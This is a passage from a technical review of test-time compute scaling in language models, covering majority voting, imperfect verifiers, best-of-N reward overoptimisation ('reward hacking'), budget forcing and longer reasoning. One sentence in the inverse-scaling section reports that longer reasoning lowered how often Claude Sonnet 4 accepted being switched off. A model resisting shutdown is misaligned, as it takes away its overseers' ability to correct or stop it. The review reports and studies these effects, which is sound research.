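Liu also proved that, without further assumptions, accuracy at any finite set of budgets can't determine long-run accuracy. The difficulty comes from questions the model answers correctly about half the time. As votes are added, majority-vote accuracy approaches 100% on a question the model gets right 51% of the time and 0% on one it gets right 49% of the time. With 101 votes, however, those accuracies are still about 58% and 42%. An evaluator who sees accuracy improve from one vote to nine therefore can't safely extend the curve to a thousand.

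### More than two possible answers

With two possible answers, the vote favours the correct one only if the model is right more than half the time. With more answers, the correct one can win with much less support, provided that the errors are spread out. Liu compares questions with the same success rate but different errors. For a model that is right 40% of the time, there are two extreme cases with three options:

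- If all the errors fall on one wrong option, that option has 60% of the votes. Three votes lower accuracy to 35.2%, and accuracy tends to zero.
- If the errors split evenly, each wrong option has 30%. Three votes raise accuracy to 42.4%, and accuracy tends to 100%.

On the 500 MATH problems mentioned earlier, Bay and Yearick found that the one-billion-parameter Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. More than half of the problems that voting can solve are therefore ones the model gets wrong at least half the time.

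A record of which samples were correct is enough to calculate coverage but not voting accuracy, which also depends on which wrong answers agreed with each other. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) derive upper and lower bounds on voting accuracy for cases where the answers themselves weren't saved. They tested these bounds on stored outputs from recent reasoning models. On one benchmark, recording the number of options and how often the model gave no answer made the bounds less than half as wide.

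### Falls and plateaus in practice

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-3.5 by collecting 400 answers to each question and drawing from them to simulate votes. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. One claim was that all American ballots arriving after election day would be thrown out. The model correctly rejected it 34% of the time but answered that there was not enough evidence 56% of the time, so a large vote always gets this claim wrong.

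On a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy also rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Chen and colleagues classed 53% of these questions as easy and 47% as difficult, and showed that more votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the difficult ones. This is partly true by definition, because they called a question easy if a large enough vote gets it right. The more informative finding is that nearly half the questions were difficult in this sense. Chen and colleagues also fitted a curve for each question using results at a few vote counts, and the average of these curves closely predicted accuracy at other counts.

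These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, and the questions were multiple-choice, so its errors could be spread across only a few wrong answers.

Bay and Yearick measured a plateau in voting accuracy rather than a fall. On GSM8K, using Brown and colleagues' samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting accuracy levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%. The 70B model's voting accuracy levelled off at 97%. On the 500 MATH problems, the one-billion-parameter model scored about 27% with one sample. Voting raised its accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples, and accuracy changed little between 64 and 256, while coverage reached 88%.

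In *When More Sampling Hurts*, neither average accuracy curve clearly went down. More sampling provably hurts on individual problems whose most common answer is wrong, but on these benchmarks the gains on other problems were large enough to hide the harm. The models are also old and small, so the levels of their plateaus are weak evidence about current models.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

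Voting can hurt on most questions and still help on average because it can gain more on some questions than it can lose on others. If the model is right 10% of the time on a question, voting can lose at most 10 points, whereas if it is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread across different answers, voting can gain up to 60. In this study, the largest gains were 66 and 70 points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

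The result shows that a nearly flat average can hide large changes in which questions the system gets right. It does not imply that most users of voting are making a mistake, because the average is the right measure for someone who cares equally about every question. Also, the benchmark has four options per question, so the Llama model was barely better than guessing.

### Reasoning models and adaptive vote counts

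Voting still seems to help with newer models. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) generated at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open models on four benchmarks (two years of AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500). They report that voting accuracy generally increases with the number of samples, with few exceptions in the literature. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four benchmarks.

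Majority voting may bring smaller gains for reasoning models, however. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. On questions without a fixed list of options, the models produced only 43% to 65% as many distinct answers. A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, so voting is less likely to correct a reasoning model's errors. Agreement among its samples is also weaker evidence that they are right. Reasoning doesn't necessarily lower voting accuracy overall, because it also makes correct answers more common.

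Althoubi tried to improve on majority voting by giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model tested beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. In one case, a high probability on the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

Varying the number of votes by problem works better, at least for saving money. Komiyama and colleagues' method draws one answer at a time and, after each draw, estimates how strongly the evidence suggests that the leading answer really is the model's most common one. It stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the budget runs out. Three matching answers may be enough on an easy problem, while a problem whose top answers are nearly tied gets many more samples. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average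 of about 3 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and about 10 matched a fixed 100.

This rule only finds the most common answer sooner, so its accuracy is still limited by how often that answer is right. Bahuguna found the same with a simpler rule, which drew eight samples and went on to 64 only if fewer than three quarters of them agreed. Its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes, with 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. A rule that always picked the best number of votes for each question might have added 10 to 14 points over a single sample, but agreement was too poor a guide to achieve that. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

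Raising the limit requires changing which answer is most common. Komiyama and colleagues did this by mixing models that make different mistakes. With unlimited votes on the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and a weaker Nvidia model 73.0%, while a weighted mixture of the two would reach 93.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the mixture would solve one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B alone.

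Another option is to gather new evidence and sometimes overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares three sources of evidence on competition mathematics: further reasoning by the same model, running programs, and reasoning by a different model. It counts "rescues", which correct a wrong answer, separately from "regressions", which replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A method with ten rescues and eight regressions has the same net gain as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it is much riskier for a user who relied on the answers that were already correct. When the evidence came from programs, changing the level of agreement needed to keep the majority answer had little effect on the overall accuracy gain, but it did change the number of regressions.

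## What happens when an imperfect checker picks the answer?

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals coverage. But most verifiers make mistakes, which limit accuracy. Bay and Yearick treat this limit separately from the limit on voting.

Some verifiers accept or reject each answer, as unit tests do, so a program can keep sampling until an answer passes. Extra attempts then never lower accuracy, although they can turn "no answer" into a wrong answer. In best-of-N, the verifier instead scores every answer, and extra attempts can lower accuracy.

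### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the verifier accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong answers at a rate $f$. An attempt yields a right answer that passes with probability $pt$, and a wrong answer that passes with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the program tries again. The share of passing answers that are right, known as the precision, is therefore

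$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula because a rejection doesn't change the probabilities for the next attempt. Retrying raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If $p$ is 0.1, then 1,000 attempts give on average 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones, and 45 of the wrong ones pass. The precision is 100/145, or 69%. If $p$ is 0.01, about 50 wrong answers pass for every 10 right ones, and the precision is 17%.

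Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that accuracy with up to $N$ attempts is

$$S_N=\frac{pt}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right],\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f.$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Accuracy rises with every attempt and levels off at the precision.

Now mix the two types of problem equally, and score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Average score |
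|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 17.9% | 16.3% | 0.016 |
| 8 | 27.9% | 27.2% | 0.007 |
| 20 | 38.9% | 44.2% | −0.053 |
| 50 | 42.5% | 55.2% | −0.127 |
| No limit | 42.9% | 57.1% | −0.142 |

Accuracy rises towards 43%, but the score peaks at four attempts and ends at −0.14. The accuracy curve can't show this peak because accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as no answer.

The expected score peaks because the problems are a mixture of easier and harder ones. Each attempt the program makes on an easier problem adds 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 to the expected score, while each attempt on a harder one subtracts about 0.04. The program finishes the easier problems sooner, so later attempts go mostly to the harder ones, and from the fifth attempt on, the losses outweigh the gains. If a wrong answer lost two points instead of one, the best number of attempts would be zero.

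For the same reason, answers that pass later are less likely to be right, even though the precision on any single problem never changes. In this example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is right 54% of the time, compared with 32% for one that first passes on the twentieth attempt and 18% for one that first passes on the fiftieth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real mathematical solutions. Human experts rechecked solutions that had passed a practical verifier and found more errors where the model had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

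### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in code. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the expanded tests to decide whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

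One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted each number to a whole number, and the function passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, so many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

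The researchers then assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for no program, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed. They calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts, repeating the calculation over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts. The calculation included no penalty for computation, so the harm from more attempts came entirely from wrong programs.

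A model that divides tasks into easy and hard explains most of this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest were hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests. With these values, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. The limits are low because nearly all the easy tasks are finished after two attempts, and on the hard ones a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right.

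Some models were exceptions to the finding that the best number of attempts is finite and low. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with more attempts, and the best limit was much higher, especially when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they had no evidence of how much harm a wrong program does in a real deployment. The models are now old and the tasks very easy, so the argument matters more than the figure of five attempts.

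Iyengar's results are compatible with theirs, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes even if the tests accept a larger share of them. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, its precision is 97%. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept only 1.5% of its errors, its precision is 88%.

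### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A buyer with a fixed budget can draw more samples, add a second model or check each answer more carefully. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses between these options using a pilot set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. It estimates how often each model succeeds and how often the verifier errs, uses the formula to predict each option's accuracy, and picks the best.

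Iyengar tested SPLIT on existing samples from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. On tasks outside the pilot, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. "Use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, where he simulated the verifier, mainly because the smallest budgets did not cover even one sample from that model. Few buyers would follow the rule then, so the smaller losses are more informative.

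Extra checks don't always improve accuracy. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges, drew a judge at random for each check, and accepted an answer if most of the verdicts drawn were favorable. With unlimited samples, extra checks lower accuracy on a task if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of right answers.

On MATH-500, using nine checks instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, and accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding judges mostly repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for right ones by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

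A stricter verifier also rejects more right answers, so it is worth using only when the model has enough attempts to make up for them. For a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of real software bugs, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result, given this trade-off and the range of answers the model produces.

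Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from mixing them. On MATH, the best mixture of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, but would have gained 5 if their failures were independent. In a simulation on CodeContests, stopping each task as soon as an answer passed the checker kept accuracy about the same and used 5% to 25% less of the inference budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised accuracy by about half a point.

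SPLIT is better at choosing between options than at predicting accuracy. With a simulated verifier, its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same pilot. With real unit tests, its advantage shrank to about half a point, and the power law was more accurate for best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified. The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and the pilot has to resemble the later tasks and models.

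The plateau in accuracy can be almost impossible to see at small budgets. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower accuracy by at most $N$ times the average of $f$. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the loss after ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

In best-of-N, an answer's score reflects its quality plus the scoring model's error, so choosing the highest score favours both good answers and overrated ones. As $N$ grows, the sample includes more unusual answers, and one of them is more likely to get a very high score by mistake. A scoring model is also known as a reward model, so researchers call the resulting decline in accuracy reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

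*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using one reward model, the "gold" model, to represent true quality and another, the proxy, to guide the choice. As optimisation for the proxy score increased, the gold score rose to a maximum and then fell. Larger language models gained less from the selection but overoptimised by about the same amount. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula that also includes the amount of data used to train the proxy. It accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which included best-of-N. A 70-billion-parameter model replaced the human raters in those experiments, so the formula may fit less well with real people.

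For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a race. It succeeds only if the top-scoring right answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If wrong scores are more spread out, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best right one, even if wrong answers score lower on average. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point, $n^\star$:

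$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

When scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, and the means are one point apart, the turning point $n^\star$ is about 7 samples. A modest improvement in the scoring model that moves the means two points apart raises it to about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score the 10,000 samples per problem from *Large Language Monkeys*. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Depending on the model and benchmark, best-of-N accuracy kept rising slowly, levelled off or fell. They also proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the lower one as the wrong answers, and stops sampling after the estimated point where accuracy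 starts to fall. They demonstrated it on a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimisation. The rule improved accuracy and saved many samples where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but it did not improve accuracy elsewhere.

The same rise and fall appears elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it on GSM8K with standard best-of-N, while results kept improving as $N$ grew under a more pessimistic way of scoring. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that choose physical actions from images and instructions, and found that larger $N$ increasingly favoured candidates with overoptimistic scores. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly.

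### A method that does not get worse with N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much best-of-N can lose. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the scoring model on the language model's own responses (the root of the mean squared error). Let $C$ measure how rarely the language model produces responses like those of an ideal system. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $N$ is large enough compared with $C$, the average shortfall from the ideal is at most about

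$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them. They increase the second, because the scoring model has more chances to make a serious mistake. The two terms balance when $N$ is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. For example, with $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 100 samples. A scoring model with a tenth of the error would allow about 460.

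Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, because an upper limit alone doesn't show that performance declines. These are worst cases, and a particular scoring model may do much better. When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is, in theory, nearly as good as any method that has only the same samples and scores.

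In best-of-$N$, the number of responses $N$ sets both how much computation to use and how far to trust the scoring model. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two. It draws $N$ responses, calculates a cutoff from their scores, then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A very high score makes a response more likely to win, but only by a limited factor, so one unusually high score among thousands rarely decides the outcome. A separate setting controls how strict this limit is.

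The method's guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows, and with the right setting it matches the best guarantee any method could have with the same information. Actual performance can still decline if it starts above the guarantee, but it can't fall below that level.

The experiments used mathematics and science questions, several small language models and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K with a budget of 8,192 responses, relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini.

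| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Choosing a better reward model mattered more than choosing a better selection rule. The comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned its caution setting but held best-of-N at 8,192 samples. Stopping best-of-N earlier might have avoided the loss.

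Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often a judge would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one, which is closer to how developers train reward models. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal, and the method from Block's earlier paper can do arbitrarily worse. As in that paper, too large an $N$ causes overoptimisation, so they propose another variant whose performance provably does not decay as $N$ grows.

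### Better verifiers move the limit

Advocates of repeated sampling can reply that all these limits come from the verifier, and that verifiers can improve. The mixed benchmark above supports this argument. If the verifier accepted 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, precision would rise from 69% to 96% on the easier problems and from 17% to 67% on the harder ones. The score would no longer peak, but would keep rising towards 0.63 as the number of attempts grew.

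With equal rewards and penalties, an attempt helps on average only if $pt$ exceeds $(1-p)f$. If the problem is hard and the verifier accepts every right answer, the false acceptance rate must be lower than about the model's success rate. A problem the model solves once in 10,000 attempts needs a verifier that accepts fewer than one in 10,000 wrong answers. Proof checkers can meet that standard, but a handful of unit tests usually can't.

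*T1* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting with two possible answers, that a less noisy verifier raises best-of-N accuracy for every $N \geq 2$. It proposes letting the verifier use tools, such as code execution, to filter out wrong solutions.

Iyengar's tests show that an improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to another. On MATH-500, Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score, reached 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, selection by the same kind of combined score reached only about 43%, while a single judge call per answer reached 46% to 49%.

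A verifier's error rates also depend on which language model wrote the answers. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to reset, so a developer who switches to a stronger language model may have to write new tests.

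## Do longer reasoning and wider search keep raising accuracy?

A model can also use a larger budget to reason longer in a single chain, or to run a search that develops several partial solutions at once. Drawing more samples can never reduce coverage, but extra reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a search can discard the only path to the right answer.

### Forcing a model to reason for longer

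A reasoning model normally stops reasoning when it generates a special end marker. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to override this. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker itself, and the model has to answer using the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds three.

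The researchers tested this on s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 worked solutions. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gains had flattened by the time the program had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which accuracy rises with length and then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

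*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing to trace the curve in more detail. It tested s1-32B and R1-32B (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) on 60 AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond.

| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
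| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

Accuracy rises a lot up to 8,000 tokens, but the fall at the end is very small. R1-32B drops 0.9 points on AIME, about half of one problem. The paper describes taking one deterministic answer per problem, which would let scores move only in steps of 1.7 points, so it is unclear where the 0.9 comes from. The 95% confidence interval reported for the drop, 0.4 to 1.4 points, is also implausibly narrow for 60 problems. On GPQA, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens, and the later fall amounts to five questions.

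Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right as the budget grew. These counts are hard to use. Each is described as covering all changes from a given budget onwards, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the published number of right-to-wrong changes grows from 31 to 83.

Their results by difficulty are more plausible. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A single limit for every problem therefore wastes tokens on some and cuts others short.

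Budget forcing pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped. Some newer models instead have a reasoning-effort setting, and the evidence for these is more favourable. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 80 answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each of 186 recent competition problems at each effort level, and had another model score them. The top-scoring answer was right 58.1% of the time at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high. The gain from medium to high was smaller than the gain from low to medium, and 16% of answers at high effort hit the 81,920-token limit, compared with none at low effort.

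### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy more clearly on tasks that researchers designed to produce this effect. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

Their simplest tasks hide a trivial question among irrelevant details. One prompt says that the user has a board game and a video game. It also gives a 13% probability that they are imported, says that the number of games is probably even, and asks how many games there are. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it returned to the simple reading several times but then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

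There were 2,500 questions with distracting mathematics and 2,500 with distracting Python code, and the right answer was always 2. In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study and sleep. The last main task was 200 logic puzzles, in which the models used a list of clues to work out, for example, who sits where and plays which sport.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one set of runs, they gave the Claude and open models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and they set the OpenAI models to low, medium or high effort. In the other set, they said nothing about length, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

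| Task | As the requested length grew | From the shortest answers to the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with distracting mathematics | Claude models fell, Opus 4 from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 and o3-mini stayed near 100% | Claude and open models fell, R1 from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with distracting code | Claude models fell, Opus 4 to about 80%; OpenAI models rose | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 fell; most others changed little |
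| Predicting grades | Mixed; Claude Opus 4 and R1 got worse | Mostly flat or erratic |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini tended to rise; most others fluctuated | All nine models fell |

Longer reasoning can make a model rely more on weaker predictors, as happened in the grade prediction task. Hours of study were the best predictor in the data, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades removed the problem for nearly all the models.

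OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractors, but it had trouble with questions that resembled a famous puzzle. One question mentions a room of people and the 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

On standard benchmarks, however, accuracy barely changed with the requested reasoning length. This was true for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM8K and three other sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which contains irrelevant details, though easier ones than in the new tasks. But the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so they are a weak test of long reasoning. Accuracy also mostly stayed flat or rose on nine older tasks chosen because larger models had done worse on them than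 smaller ones. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting questions by two points at most.

Gema and colleagues show that longer reasoning can make a capable model worse, even on a question it gets right immediately. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because they deliberately searched for such tasks and most of the questions are artificial. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these distractors. The Claude models lost accuracy on the distracting-mathematics questions even when the prompt told them that they need not use all their tokens, so the effect is not just a result of telling a model to fill its budget. Real prompts often contain irrelevant material too, for example when a search tool returns loosely related documents.

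Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that don't test ability. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other 14 sets of safety-related questions showed no clear trend.

### Long chains and hard problems

Problem difficulty can explain why long answers are wrong more often than short ones, a pattern commonly used to argue against long reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues let R1-32B stop by itself on 560 mathematics problems, 71.9% of its answers with fewer than 4,000 tokens were right, compared with 44.7% of those with more than 12,000. They treat this as evidence that their results with forced lengths also hold for natural ones. But the long and short answers were mostly to different problems, and the long ones tended to come from harder ones.

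Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 90% of them right. It uses 10,000 on each hard problem and gets 40% right, but would get only 20% right if it had to stop at 2,000. The long answers are less than half as accurate as the short ones, even though the extra reasoning doubled accuracy on the hard problems.

Gema and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question, which removes the differences between problems. But an answer may still be long because of an early mistake. A model that misreads a clue in a logic puzzle will eventually reach a contradiction, and may then generate thousands of tokens trying to resolve it. In that case, a tighter budget would not have prevented the mistake.

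Results on the logic puzzles suggest that it matters who sets the length of the reasoning. When the models chose the length, longer answers were less accurate for all nine, but several models did better when the researchers requested more reasoning. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when left to themselves. They also observed that in the longest answers, models tested many hypotheses, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. That fits the other explanation at least as well.

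The same contrast appears with s1-32B. Budget forcing raised its accuracy, but when Muennighoff and colleagues instead kept drawing answers until one fitted a given token limit, accuracy fell as length increased. Whether accuracy rises or falls with length can therefore depend on how the reasoning came to be that long. Experiments in which researchers changed the budget are the relevant ones for setting a budget. Natural lengths are more useful for choosing among answers the model has already produced.

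### Searching over partial solutions

Search spreads the budget over several unfinished solutions and uses a scoring model to select which ones the language model extends. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* describes a version that uses a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step is to lead to the right answer.

Some tree searches can go back to a branch that they set aside earlier. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program chooses the next step $a$ from a partial solution $z$ by looking for the largest value of

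$$Q(z,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(z)}{n(z,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value of taking step $a$ from $z$, based on earlier attempts that went through it. The program has visited $z$ a total of $n(z)$ times and tried $a$ from there $n(z,a)$ times. The square root is large for steps the program has rarely tried, so a few bad results don't rule out a branch for good. The constant $c$ sets how much of the budget goes to exploring such steps.

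Beam search keeps only a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage. Hariri and colleagues point out that once it has discarded every partial solution that leads to a right answer, no later computation can recover one. If a scorer keeps the right partial solution 95% of the time at each of ten steps, the search reaches the right answer only about 60% of the time. Discarding a partial solution is completely safe only if a check proves that it can't lead to a right answer, and learned scorers generally can't prove this.

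A wider beam might seem to solve this, since it keeps more partial solutions at each step. But it can also lose a right answer that a narrower beam would have found. Suppose that the program scores each path by its probability under the language model:

- Step A has probability 0.6. Its best continuation leads to the right answer and has probability 0.3, so the path scores 0.18.
- Step B has probability 0.4. It has two continuations, both leading to wrong answers, with probability 0.5 each, so both paths score 0.20.

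A beam of one keeps only A, takes its best continuation and finds the right answer. A beam of two keeps both A and B, but B's two continuations then score highest, so the search drops the right one. The wider search finds more probable text, as intended, but that text gives the wrong answer.

Much of the interest in scorer-guided search goes back to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which appeared shortly before o1. The paper tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on the MATH benchmark. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage disappeared at large ones. It helped most on questions of medium or high difficulty. On easy questions it showed signs of overoptimising the scorer, and on the hardest ones no method helped much.

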